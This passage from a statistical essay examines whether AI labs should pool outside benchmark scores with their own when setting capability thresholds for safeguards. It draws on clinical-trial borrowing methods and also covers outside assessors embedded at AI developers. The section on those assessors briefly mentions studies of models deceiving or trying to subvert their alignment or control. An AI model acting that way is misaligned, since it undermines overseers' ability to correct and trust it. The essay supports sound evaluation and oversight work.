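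The choice of source models matters even more. Results from Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted each other to within 1 point. A prior built from the smaller Gemma 3 12B led to errors above 10 points, and one built from Gemini 3 Pro led to errors above 7. Models from the same developer are therefore not necessarily similar. Huang and colleagues found that a badly chosen source could make the error up to 100 times as large.

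ProEval therefore groups models by their results on other benchmarks and uses only the models in the new model's group. On one benchmark, it remained competitive with random sampling even for three models that were unlike the rest. But a developer testing its most capable model yet may have few similar models to draw on, and ProEval gives no estimate if the group contains fewer than three models.

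## Rerunning the tests instead of borrowing

A lab that cannot reliably estimate a correction or a discount needs neither if it runs the tests itself. It tests every model it wants to compare on the same benchmark version, with the same harness, limits and grader. If an outside result exists, the lab reports it beside its own and never averages the two.

In the running example, the lab would report 60%, with an interval from 53% to 67%, and add that an outside evaluator got 70% on version 1 with a different harness. The lab would not have to defend a value of a0. Readers would also see the 10-point gap and know that something about the two tests needs explaining, which they could not tell from a combined estimate of 63% alone.

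Clinical statisticians make a similar case for *concurrent controls*, patients who get the standard treatment in the same trial and over the same period as those who get the new one. In *The use of external controls*, Burger, Gerlinger and colleagues (2021) list the biases that can come from using control patients from outside the trial. Standard care may have improved since those patients were treated, doctors may have judged their outcomes differently, and researchers may have picked them after seeing their results. A lab that looks at several leaderboards before choosing one to borrow from introduces the same selection bias. Burger and colleagues warn that dynamic borrowing reduces such biases but does not remove them.

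They still think data from outside patients can be useful when a randomized trial is impossible. Drug companies often borrow such data because a disease is rare or a placebo would be unethical. A lab seldom has such a good reason to borrow, since it can test its own model whenever it likes.

### Why borrowing amounts to moving the cut-off

A *type I error* is declaring an effect, or a threshold crossed, when it is not so. *Power* is the chance of declaring it when it is so. Dynamic borrowing seems to promise more power at no cost in type I error, because it discards outside data that conflict with the new data. Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019), in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials*, proved that it cannot keep this promise in many common tests. Applied to the lab's decision on safeguards, their argument has four steps:

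1. The lab wants to know whether the target score is above 65%. Without outside data, it counts the tasks its model solved and acts if the count reaches a cut-off.
2. This rule is *uniformly most powerful*. Among all rules with the same maximum type I error, it has the best chance of detecting a target score above 65%, whatever that score is. The maximum occurs when the target score is exactly 65%.
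3. The outside result is a fixed number by the time the lab runs its test. For every possible count from 0 to 200, the lab can work out in advance which discount the data would set and whether it would then act. Even the most elaborate borrowing method comes down to a list of counts that lead to action.
4. That list is a rule based on the internal count alone, so it cannot have more power than a plain cut-off with the same maximum type I error.

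The table gives cut-offs for some of the methods in earlier sections, assuming the lab adds safeguards whenever the probability that the target score is above 65% is more than one half.

| Method | Solved tasks needed, out of 200 | Needless safeguards if target is 60% | Needless safeguards if target is 65% | Missed safeguards if target is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No borrowing | 131 | 6% | 47% | 7% |
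| Power prior, a0 = 0.2 | 126 | 21% | 75% | 1% |
| Robust mixture, equal starting weights | 123 | 36% | 87% | under 1% |
| Full pooling | 106 | 98% | nearly 100% | nearly 0% |

A lab that ignored the outside result but set its cut-off at 126 would make the same decisions as one that borrowed at a0 = 0.2. If a regulator required the original maximum of 47%, the borrowing lab would have to require a higher probability before acting. Its cut-off would return to 131, and the outside data would have no effect on the decision. The same is true at the 5% maximum common in medicine, where the lab would need 142 solved tasks with or without borrowing.

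Kopp-Schneider and colleagues worked through a trial that aimed to show a response rate above 20% in 40 children, using a treatment that had helped 12 of 40 adults. Without borrowing, the trial needed 13 responders and had a type I error of 4.3%. A fixed discount of 0.5, a robust mixture and a hierarchical model each lowered the requirement to 12 responders and raised the error to 8.8%. A power prior with an adaptive discount lowered it to 11 and raised the error to about 16%. When they tightened each method's probability threshold to bring the error back below 5%, all four methods required 13 responders again.

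Borrowing can even reduce power. One deliberately extreme design borrowed from 100 adults only if the children's response rate matched the adults' 30% exactly. Keeping the error rate below 5% then meant declaring success with 12 responders but not with 13, 14 or 15.

The proof treats the outside data as fixed. If both results were still unknown and came from the same distribution, planning to pool them could raise power without raising the type I error. A lab that has already read the published score can't do this, and its error rate depends partly on chance variation in that score. In *Simulating and Reporting Frequentist Operating Characteristics of Clinical Trials*, Kopp-Schneider, Wiesenfarth and colleagues (2023) simulated a trial with 25 patients that borrowed data from 20 outside patients at a discount of 0.5. The nominal type I error was 2.5%. When the outside patients' treatment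 truly worked, the actual error ranged from 0.7% to 41.9% across 100 simulated outside data sets. The paper recommends comparing any borrowing method with a test that doesn't borrow but has the same type I error. For a lab considering a0 = 0.2, that test uses the cut-off of 126.

### When the extra errors are acceptable

Kopp-Schneider and colleagues would give up strict control of type I error rather than stop borrowing. The maximum type I error rate is taken over every score the model might have, although the model has only one. If the outside result is accurate for the target, borrowing makes the lab's actual decision more reliable. The lab therefore has to judge whether it has good reason to trust the outside result, which cannot be determined from the proof.

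Some researchers openly accept the extra errors. *Bayesian methods*, an article on sepsis research, defends the plan for TIGRIS, a trial whose prior is based on an earlier trial, EUPHRATES. The plan states that if the treatment does nothing, the analysis has more than a 5% chance of finding a benefit at a 95% threshold. The article also acknowledges that a stricter threshold would cancel the gain in power, so anyone who cares most about type I error has no reason to use the prior.

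A lab can also limit how large a difference between the sources it will consider. *Large Sample Inference with Dynamic Information Borrowing* (Tarima, Calderazzo and Homan, 2025) shows that, in large samples, borrowing is useless for testing if the type I error must stay at its limit for any difference between the sources. But if the analyst can rule out differences above a certain size, some borrowing methods have more power over part of the remaining range.

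Their example concerns extremely premature infants in Wisconsin, of whom 37 out of 94 (39.4%) died. The national death rate, based on 20,000 infants, was 38.4%. The p-values below measure the evidence that Wisconsin's true rate is above one third. Smaller values mean stronger evidence.

| Assumed difference between Wisconsin and the nation | p-value |
|---|---|
| Could be any size | 0.116 |
| At most 5 points | 0.042 |
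| None | below 0.0001 |

The result stops being significant at the usual 0.05 level if the difference could exceed 8.7 points. Tarima and colleagues insist that the limit on this difference has to come from expert judgement, because the data always contain less information about the difference between the sources than about the quantity of interest. A lab would also have to set its limit before its run, because after seeing a 10-point gap it could hardly defend assuming that the two tests differ by at most 3 points.

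In *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs*, Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues (2025) limit how much borrowing can inflate the type I error rate. They translate each borrowing decision into the equivalent threshold for a test without borrowing, then keep that threshold within limits fixed in advance. The lab could rule that no outside result may lower its cut-off below 128. If the target score were 60%, the lab would then add needless safeguards in at most 14% of runs. Where to set the limit depends on how serious each kind of error is.

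The proof also concerns hypothesis tests, and a lab may only want a good estimate. Tarima and colleagues found that no borrowing method has the smallest error at every level of conflict between the sources, but that analysts can choose the trade-off. For the Wisconsin data, they picked a setting that would cut the mean squared error by about half if the sources agreed and raise it by at most 25% if they didn't. That trade-off is reasonable for a lab that thinks close agreement is likely. For a row in a comparison table, reducing the mean squared error in this way seems a better goal than strictly controlling type I error.

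The proof does not apply to designs that have no uniformly most powerful test. One example is the *basket trial*, in which doctors give one treatment to several groups of patients, such as people with different tumours. Sauer, Ritz and Kieser (2026) show in *How to optimize dynamic borrowing in basket trials* that borrowing between the groups can raise power in some scenarios, though no design is best in all of them. A lab that tests one model on several subjects at once is in a similar position and might gain by borrowing between subjects. This doesn't help with the running example, which has one model, one threshold and an outside result that is already fixed.

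### Using outside results only as a predictor

A lab can use outside data without treating them as evidence about the level of its own score. In the medical version of this method, statisticians fit a model to data from earlier patients to predict outcomes from initial characteristics, such as age and severity of illness. They then use the model to predict an outcome for each patient in the new trial and adjust the trial's results for these predictions. If one treatment group happens to contain patients with a better outlook, the adjustment accounts for that.

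Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Power in Randomized Controlled Trials with Time-to-Event Endpoints*, extend this approach to trials that measure the time until an event such as death. They call it "risk-free" because a bad prediction model cannot bias the result or inflate the type I error in large samples, and at worst the trial gains no precision. If the prediction correlates at r with the outcome measure, the variance falls by about r², so a correlation of 0.5 reduces it by about a quarter.

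The guarantee comes from randomization. The trial assigns the new treatment at random, so the two groups have the same predicted outcomes on average, even if every prediction is far too optimistic. The analysis never counts the old patients' results as results of the new trial.

A benchmark has no treatment groups, but a lab can choose at random which tasks to run. Statisticians use the term *control variate* for a quantity with a known average that helps to correct a noisy estimate. Carrying the idea over from patients to tasks is an extrapolation from the clinical work, though the mathematics is standard. The lab needs the evaluator's result on every task in the list. It runs a random sample of those tasks itself and calculates

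estimate = y − b(x − X)

Here y is the share of sampled tasks solved in the lab's run, x is the share of the same tasks solved in the evaluator's run, and X is the evaluator's score on the whole list. b describes how strongly the two runs' results are related.

Suppose the lab wants its own score on all 500 tasks of version 1 but pays to run only 100, and its model solves 65. The evaluator's run had solved 74% of those 100 tasks and 70% of all 500, so the sample was slightly easy. In the previous section's example, the lab's run solved 84 of the 105 anchor tasks that the evaluator's run had solved (80%) and 9 of the other 45 (20%). The difference between those two rates gives b = 0.6, so the corrected estimate is 65 − 0.6 × 4 = 62.6%.

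The correlation between the two runs on the anchor tasks is 0.57, so the correction removes about 32% of the variance. The standard error falls from about 4.3 points to 3.6, roughly as if the lab had run a third more tasks.

If b is fixed in advance, the correction cannot bias the estimate, whatever the evaluator did. Extra retries in a generous harness, for example, may raise the evaluator's score, but they raise it on both the sample and the whole list, and x still equals X on average over many random samples. Estimating b from the same sample adds a small bias, which shrinks as the sample grows. ProEval's prior, by contrast, works only if the lab chooses suitable source models.

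The method helps less when the benchmark version changes. The 50 new tasks in version 2 have no outside results, and the maintainers chose the 150 anchor tasks, so the lab cannot treat them as a random sample of version 1. It could run all 50 new tasks and a random half of the anchors, then apply the correction only to the anchor results. But the lab in the running example has already run all 200 tasks, so it has no results left to predict. The control variate reduces the number of tasks a lab needs to rerun, which matters most when it has many models or settings to test.

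### What a rerun costs, and what it cannot buy

At the earlier price of about $5,300 for one attempt at each of 200 tasks, testing ten rival models would cost about $53,000, or about $265,000 with five attempts per task. A large developer can afford this, yet only eight of the 40 reports in Türkoğlu's review reran every model they compared. A lab also cannot rerun a model that its maker has withdrawn or never released.

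Using one protocol for every model can also favor the lab's own model, because engineers know that model best and tend to build a harness that suits it. In Bulut's leaderboard data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in a harness that was a poor one for GPT-4o. Rerunning both models in that harness would remove the difference in method, but the comparison would still be misleading. Printing the rival's best published score beside the rerun would at least alert readers to the problem.

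The more serious loss from rerunning the tests in-house is independence. If the lab's harness has a bug, or its staff stop looking for errors once they like the score, another internal run will probably repeat the mistake. The outside result was valuable partly because someone else produced it. Keeping that independence while removing the differences in method would require an outside evaluator to test the same model on the same tasks under the lab's conditions.

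### Outside assessors working inside the labs

Two developers have recently given outsiders internal access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, but EconoTimes adds that the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

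METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing material.

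OpenAI followed in November by making agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The assessors publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control. The team's access is limited to an agreed scope, but it may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's project comes closest to checking a lab's own scores. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception.

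Critics doubt that these arrangements go far enough. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but agrees that the access falls short of the promise. A month before METR's access began, Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR was too small, too socially close to Anthropic and too dependent on Anthropic's permission to act as a real check. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

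Assessors with the kind of access used in the METR, Apollo Research and Transluce projects could rerun a capability benchmark, although those projects did not. In the running example, an assessor could run the lab's model on all 200 tasks of version 2 in the lab's harness. Agreement with the lab's result would show that the lab had run and reported its test correctly. The rerun would add little precision, because both runs would use the same tasks, and it would not reveal a fault in the shared harness. Repeating the test in the assessor's own harness would cost about another $5,300, and the difference between the assessor's two runs would directly measure the effect of the harness on this model.

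Outsiders could use such a result only if the assessor published enough detail. A developer might regard its prompts, tools or token limits as confidential, and redacting them would leave readers with another score whose test conditions they don't know. Delays and redactions could also distort the published record if developers used them mostly on unfavourable results. An assessor with the right to disclose redactions, as METR had at Anthropic, can tell readers that something is missing, but they still won't know whether it would have raised or lowered the score.

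## Whether a compatibility check can find the conflict that matters

A lab that neither reruns the outside test nor fixes a discount in advance has to judge from the two scores whether they measure the same thing. The simplest rule is *test-then-pool*, which Viele, Berry and colleagues describe for medical trials in *Use of historical control data for assessing treatment effects in clinical trials*. The lab tests whether chance could explain the difference between the two results. If so, it pools them at full weight; otherwise, it ignores the outside result.

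In the running example, the 10-point gap is 2.5 standard errors, above the usual cut-off of 1.96, so the lab would ignore the outside result and report 60%. With 124 solved tasks, the lab would still report its own result, 62.0%, and the chance that the target score exceeds 65% would be about 18%. With 125, it would pool the results and report 67.9%, and that chance would rise to about 94%. Viele and colleagues' example has a similarly abrupt change. With 108 responses among 200 new patients, the analysis excludes all 100 earlier patients, and with 109 it includes them all.

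This jump makes estimates worse when moderate gaps are common. Tarima and colleagues simulated a current sample of 1,000 and an outside sample of 100,000. Test-then-pool had a 6% smaller average error than no borrowing when the typical gap equaled the standard error of the current estimate, but a 12% larger one when the typical gap was 1.7 times that standard error. A method that reduced the outside weight gradually had smaller average errors than no borrowing in both cases, by 17% and 8% respectively.

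Commensurate priors, mixtures and estimated discounts also respond gradually, but like test-then-pool, they rely on the size of the gap relative to its standard error. Responding gradually does not strengthen that evidence when it is weak.

### Moderate gaps usually pass

The *power* of a compatibility check is its chance of detecting a real gap. The table assumes a true score of 70% under the evaluator's conditions, a lower target score for the lab, independent runs and a significance test at the 5% level. The last two columns give the average bias in the lab's final estimate, in points.

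| True gap | Detected with 200 internal tasks | Detected with unlimited internal tasks | Bias if the lab always pools | Bias with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 8% | 16% | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 5 points | 24% | 68% | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 10 points | 70% | over 99% | 7.1 | 1.1 |
| 15 points | 96% | nearly 100% | 10.7 | 0.2 |

The lab would miss a true 5-point gap about three times in four. Running more tasks would improve its chances only to a limit, because the outside score has a standard error of 2 points that the lab cannot reduce. To detect a 5-point gap 80% of the time, the lab and the outside party would each need to run about 1,400 tasks. Two independent runs of 66 tasks, the size of Terminal-Bench 4.0, would detect it about 9% of the time.

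With a looser cut-off, such as the 20% significance level, the lab would detect a 5-point gap about half the time, but it would also reject one in five outside results when the two tests matched perfectly.

A missed gap matters if it would change the decision. In the running example, the lab would add safeguards under full pooling. Subtracting 3 points from the outside score would lower the pooled score to the 65% threshold, so if differences in harness and version inflated the outside score by more than that, the decision would reverse. The check would detect a true 3-point gap only about 12% of the time.

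Passing the check also does little to make the pooled estimate more accurate. In *Considerations for pooling real-world data as a comparator cohort*, Backenroth, Royce and colleagues (2023) simulated a cancer trial that had no control group of its own and borrowed two outside groups of 25 patients each. The analysts pooled them unless a test at the 10% level found a difference. The true response rate was 50% in the trial and in one outside group, so any apparent benefit was false.

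| True rate in the second group | Chance of pooling | False positives after passing the check | False positives if always pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 4% | 4% |
| 40% | 87% | 6% | 6% |
| 30% | 67% | 14% | 13% |
| 20% | 36% | 30% | 27% |

The error rate was about the same whether or not the groups had passed the check. Suppose the true rates are 50% and 40%. The observed rates might both be 45%, and the groups would look alike, or they might match the true rates. The average is 45% either way, and that average determines the result of the trial. The same holds almost exactly when a lab pools two benchmark runs, weighted by number of tasks. With a true gap of 5 points, the pooled score is on average 3.6 points too high, even when the check has found no conflict. The overall bias in the earlier table is lower, at 1.8 points, because the lab sometimes declines to pool, and its own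 score tends to be unusually low when it declines.

Galwey (2016) asks in the subtitle of *Supplementation of a clinical trial by historical control data* whether the prospect of dynamic borrowing is "an illusion". Comparing old and new data gives a poor estimate of how much to discount the old data, so dynamic borrowing may gain little or nothing. Like Ibrahim and Chen, Galwey recommends trying a range of assumptions.

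*Externally Controlled Trials* (2026), a review of these methods, acknowledges that dynamic borrowing cannot detect every conflict in small samples but says it can still limit the damage from large ones. The fair comparison is with what the analyst would otherwise do, which may be to use a small trial alone or to pool without any safeguard. The bias columns show that the check does limit the damage, removing nearly all the bias at a true gap of 15 points and half of it at 5 points. Viele and colleagues likewise found that test-then-pool limits how far the type I error can rise, whereas under full pooling it keeps rising with the gap.

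Viele and colleagues also point out that very large conflicts may be implausible. If several large, relevant trials all found response rates near 65%, an analyst has little reason to fear that the current rate is 90%. A lab with a long record of close agreement with an evaluator could make the same argument. It would then be relying on that record, and the check would add protection against a rare large failure, such as a broken tool in one harness.

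Researchers therefore have good reason to stop and investigate when a check fails, but a pass is a poor reason to pool the data. Backenroth and colleagues similarly recommend deciding which data sets to pool from how researchers collected and defined the data, then reporting the test as a description of the results.

### Four kinds of check

The table shows how often each of several checks a lab could choose would lead it to use the outside result, under the same assumptions as before.

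| Check | No true gap | 5-point gap | 10-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 5 points | 81% | 49% | 11% |
| Significance test at 5% | 95% | 76% | 30% |
| Equivalence test with a 10-point margin | 66% | 34% | 5% |
| Prior-predictive test at full weight | 95% | 74% | 27% |
| Prior-predictive test at a0 = 0.2 | over 99% | 93% | 59% |

A *fixed threshold* compares the observed gap with a set number of points, like the 5-point rule in Reuel and colleagues' audit. It is easy to explain, and the number can reflect what matters for a decision. Most of the gaps it flags in very small runs are due to chance, but it works well in very large runs because the observed gap is close to the true gap.

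A *significance test* adjusts for sample size but assumes at the start that the lab's results and the outside results agree. A conflict is hard to prove with a small run, so the lab with the least data is the most likely to pool. With very large runs, the test rejects outside results over gaps too small to affect any decision. *Externally Controlled Trials* warns that a non-significant result does not show that the bias is negligible.

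An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof. The lab sets the largest gap it would tolerate and pools only if the data show that the true gap is smaller. Wied, Posch and Hilgers (2024), in *Evaluation of the Fill-it-up-design to use historical control data*, build a clinical trial around such a test. The trial starts with a small randomized study. If the test shows that the old and new control patients are equivalent, the analysis includes the old ones. Otherwise, the trial recruits more patients. The maximum number of new patients is larger than in an ordinary trial, so Wied and colleagues recommend the design only for exceptional cases where researchers already have strong reason to expect agreement.

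The margin is hard to set. A narrow margin protects the result, but the test may then lack power, as Wied and colleagues note. With a 5-point margin, the lab in the running example could never pass, because even if the observed scores were identical, the true scores could plausibly differ by up to about 6 points. Even with an unlimited internal run, the lab would pass only 57% of the time when the true scores were equal. It could pass with a 10-point margin, but few labs would call two tests interchangeable if their true scores might differ by nearly 10 points.

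A *prior-predictive test* asks how surprising the internal result would be if the lab's prior were right. George Box proposed checking statistical models in this way in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980), which separates criticism of a model from estimation with it. Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, narrowed the idea to a test of the prior alone. For success counts, the calculation has three steps:

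1. The lab uses its prior to calculate the probability of every possible number of solved tasks.
2. It finds the probability of the number it actually observed.
3. It adds up the probabilities of all results that are no more likely than that one. A small total indicates a conflict.

In one of Evans and Moshonov's examples, the prior is Beta(5, 20), which has a mean success rate of 20%. Nine successes in ten attempts give a total of 0.0001, a clear conflict, while one success in ten gives 0.74.

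The test's main advantage is that it checks the prior the lab will actually use, including the discount. In the running example, the total is about 0.01 if the outside result counts in full and about 0.09 at a0 = 0.2. The same 10-point gap is a conflict for a lab that expected close agreement, but not for one that allowed for a typical gap of 4 points. A lab can therefore use the test to check whether its discount was large enough. But it can also make any conflict disappear by choosing a vaguer prior. Evans and Moshonov show that under a uniform prior, the total for a fixed number of attempts is always 1.

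Software can make a pass look stronger than it is. *bayprior* (2026), which describes a package for choosing and checking priors, applies Box's test to a trial with 18 responses in 40 patients. The result is 0.50, above the default cut-off of 0.05, and the package reports the severity of conflict as "NONE". But the standard error of a response rate from 40 patients is about 8 percentage points, so a prior centred several points from the true rate would usually pass too.

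For benchmarks, an equivalence test is the most suitable check for deciding whether to pool the results fully, because an inconclusive result leads the lab to run more tasks. If the lab has already fixed a discount, a prior-predictive test is better for flagging a conflict. Neither test can recover information that the two runs do not contain.

### What an estimated discount can show

The normalized power prior replaces the pass-or-fail decision with an estimated a0. Two mathematical results show that, for two large runs, the estimate approaches 0 when they conflict but does not approach 1 when they match.

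Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2023), in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*, worked out what happens when the two scores are identical. Write r for the number of outside tasks divided by the number of internal tasks. The distribution of a0 is then, at least approximately,

π(a0 | matching scores) ∝ π(a0) × √(r·a0 / (r·a0 + 1))

Only the ratio of the two sample sizes appears in this formula, so running ten times as many tasks on both sides doesn't change the result. With a uniform prior, the mean of a0 is about 0.58 for runs of equal size. As the internal run becomes much larger than the outside one, the distribution of a0 approaches Beta(1.5, 1), which has a mean of 0.6. Even then, the chance that a0 exceeds 0.9 is only 15%, compared with 10% before the lab saw any data.

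The reason is that a match is also quite likely under a heavy discount. Setting a0 to 0.25 doubles the model's standard deviation for the outside score, so even with an unlimited internal run, an exact match is only twice as probable at full weight as at a0 = 0.25. More tasks make both standard deviations smaller but leave their ratio unchanged. Pawel and colleagues attribute this to the problem already met with τ, that the lab has only one gap to learn from. In *historical controls think cluster not parallel*, a presentation on clinical trials, Senn, Collignon and Schritz similarly emphasize the number of earlier trials over the number of patients.

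Shen, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) proved in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* that the discounting parameter a0 tends to 0 when both runs grow in proportion and the observed gap between their scores stays fixed, however small that gap is. A 1-point gap is well within the noise for runs of a few hundred tasks, but it is many standard errors for runs of a million. The model can fit a gap that large relative to the noise only by making the outside score much less precise, which means a very small a0.

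This is less alarming than it sounds, because a tiny share of a very large run can still be a useful number of tasks. Pawel and colleagues' formulas imply that, with a uniform prior, a score near 70% and two very large runs, the outside result counts on average as about 250 tasks when the scores differ by 5 points and about 1,600 when they differ by 2. These numbers stay roughly constant as the runs grow. A lab with 50,000 internal tasks would gain little from another 250, but it would not need them either. When large runs match, using an a0 of about 0.6 instead of 1 makes the final interval only about an eighth wider.

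The limits matter more for interpreting a0 than for using it. In the running example, a perfect match between the two scores gives a mean a0 of 0.56, from which a reader might wrongly conclude that the outside test was only half relevant. *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026), a review of how analysts measure borrowing, makes the general point that low borrowing may come from the model rather than from a conflict in the data.

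A uniform prior on a0 also implies that the typical gap between sources is smaller when the outside run has more tasks, which few labs would choose to assume. *Exploring the Connection Between the Normalized Power Prior and Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (Shen, Psioda and colleagues, 2024) showed that, for normal data, Chen and Ibrahim's link between a discount and the variance between sources also holds for priors on a0. For an outside run of 500 tasks, a uniform prior implies a 50% chance that the typical gap is below about 2 points, and for 5,000 tasks that threshold falls to about 0.65 points. Running more tasks does not shrink the typical gap, so the lab would do better to start from that gap, as with a fixed a0.

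The best defence of the normalized power prior is that it still responds in the right direction to conflict. Shen, Carvalho and colleagues proved that, with normal data and any fixed sample sizes, a0 is more likely to be near 1 when the two averages match exactly than when they differ at all. They also propose a way to choose a better beta prior for a0. The analyst sets the largest tolerable gap between the averages, and the method finds the prior that best encourages borrowing when the averages match and discourages it at that gap.

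Pawel and colleagues suggest other remedies, including a fixed a0 and a prior concentrated near 1. Another is *empirical Bayes*, which uses the single value of a0 that best fits the two results. In the running example, that value is about 0.05, and it would be about 0.3 if the observed gap were 5 points. When the observed gap is smaller than its standard error, about 4 points here, the best-fitting value is 1, which allows full pooling. This brings back the power problem, because with a true gap of 5 points, the observed gap would be small enough for full pooling about 38% of the time.

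### When both runs use the same tasks

The calculations so far leave out the overlap of 150 anchor tasks. This overlap makes pooled results less precise than they look and conflicts easier to detect.

Shared tasks make the pooled estimate less precise than the number of results implies, because a task that is hard in one run is usually hard in the other. If both parties had run the same 200 tasks, pooling would count 400 results. At the anchor tasks' correlation of 0.57, those results would provide only as much evidence about new tasks of the same kind as about 255 independent tasks. In the running example, the 700 pooled results are equivalent to about 560 independent tasks, so the 95% interval under full pooling should run from about 63.3% to 71.0%, instead of 63.6% to 70.5%. The correction is modest because most of the outside tasks are not anchors. It would be larger for two runs of the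 same version.

Backenroth and colleagues recommend removing duplicates when a patient appears in more than one data set. For an anchor task, a lab needs to keep both results because the two attempts took place under different conditions, but it can allow for the correlation between the results.

The same correlation makes the compatibility check more sensitive. Task difficulty affects both scores in the same direction, so part of its effect cancels when the lab subtracts one score from the other. Allowing for the anchor tasks reduces the standard error of the 10-point gap from 4.0 to 3.5 points and raises z from 2.5 to 2.8.

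The gain is larger when the lab compares the anchor tasks directly. Treating the two anchor totals, 105 and 93, as independent samples gives z = 1.5, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 14% of the time. A *paired* test ignores the tasks on which the two runs agree and considers only those that one run solved and the other did not. If b tasks were solved only outside and c only inside,

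z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

In the running example, b is 21 and c is 9, so z is 2.2. By an exact calculation, the chance of such a difference is about 4%. Every row below has the same totals, 105 and 93, but the strength of the evidence varies.

| Solved only outside | Solved only inside | Paired z |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 28 | 1.5 |
| 21 | 9 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 8 | 2.3 |
| 12 | 0 | 3.5 |

The first row is roughly what we would see if the two runs' results were unrelated, in which case pairing them gains nothing. In the last row, the lab's run solved no task that the evaluator's run missed, which is strong evidence that something in the lab's conditions held the model back.

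Pairing increases the test's power but may not increase it enough. If the runs disagree on a fifth of the anchor tasks, a paired test on 150 tasks would detect a true 5-point gap about 28% of the time, compared with 15% for an unpaired test on the same tasks. With all 500 tasks of version 1, the figures would be 71% and 39%. For a lab worried about the harness, money is therefore better spent on running more of the evaluator's own tasks than on running the same number of new ones.

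Some disagreements also come from chance, since a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Averaging several attempts per task in both runs would reduce this noise and make the paired test more sensitive.

A similar dependence arises when a lab compares its score with several leaderboards. Every gap includes the sampling error of the same internal run, so the gaps are not independent. Backenroth and colleagues had the same problem when they compared two outside groups with one trial. Cochran's Q, the standard test for differences between studies, missed real conflicts because it does not account for the shared trial. A version adjusted for this detected conflicts as often as a direct comparison of the two outside groups.

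### Agreement for the wrong reason

Even a check with perfect power can detect only a difference between the two scores. If the lab had solved 140 of its 200 tasks, its score would have matched the evaluator's 70% exactly, but very different situations could have produced that match.

| What happened | Internal score | Outside score | Success rate the lab wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two tests are equivalent and sound | 70% | 70% | 70% |
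| The evaluator's harness adds 8 points, but version 2 is 8 points easier | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| The model memorized 30% of the tasks in both versions | 70% | 70% | 57% |
| The grader in both tests accepts a quarter of all wrong answers | 70% | 70% | 60% |

In the memorization example, the training data included the answers to 30% of the tasks. The model solves all of those but only 57% of the unseen tasks, so it scores 70% overall. In the grading example, the model really solves 60% of the tasks, and the faulty grader wrongly passes a quarter of the remaining 40%.

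Every check based on the totals would show perfect agreement. With full pooling, the lab would report 70%, with a 95% interval from about 66.5% to 73.3%, which excludes both 57% and 60%. The internal run alone would also have given a wrong answer, but borrowing would make the lab more confident in it. More tasks of the same kind would increase that confidence further.

Evans and Moshonov distinguish a prior that conflicts with the data from a wrong model of how the data arose. Their check for prior-data conflict assumes that the model is right, and they advise testing the model first. Memorized answers and faulty graders break the model's assumption that each success shows real ability, so comparing the prior with the data cannot detect them. The same limit applies in clinical research, where *Summarising salient information on historical controls* proposes a structured way to judge earlier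 trials but acknowledges that even trials that look similar may be biased.

Differences that cancel out are less harmful at first. Pooling would give the right answer for this model, because the outside test's true score happens to equal the target score. But the cancellation can cause errors later if it leads the lab to conclude that the harness doesn't affect scores. When the evaluator moves to version 2 and keeps its harness, its scores will be 8 points too high for the lab's purposes, and a lab that trusts them would borrow too much.

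Task-level results can reveal this kind of cancellation. Suppose the lab's 140 successes were 93 of the 150 anchor tasks and 47 of the 50 new ones, while the evaluator's run solved 105 of the anchors. The lab's score on the identical tasks is then 8 points lower, and the paired z is still 2.2. The totals match exactly because the lab's run solved 94% of the new tasks.

The anchor tasks cannot reveal a fault that affects both runs equally. To detect it, the lab needs a test that does not share the fault. It could have people regrade a sample of answers, or it could write new tasks that could not have been in the training data. An outside result protects most against shared faults when the evaluator uses its own grader and private tasks. Those differences are also the most likely to make an ordinary compatibility check fail.

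When the scores disagree, the check does not identify which one is wrong. *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* explicitly treats the current trial as the most reliable source and discounts the earlier data whenever the two differ. Dynamic borrowing generally makes the same assumption. If a broken tool in the lab's own harness causes a large gap, the method will discard the sound outside result, and the lab will report its faulty internal score.

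## What a new benchmark version does to a score

A compatibility check uses only the scores, but maintainers usually publish a list of changes with a new benchmark version. A lab can often use that list to predict whether scores will rise or fall before anyone runs the new version. It can also use the list to decide which old results it can convert and which it has to replace.

### Four kinds of change

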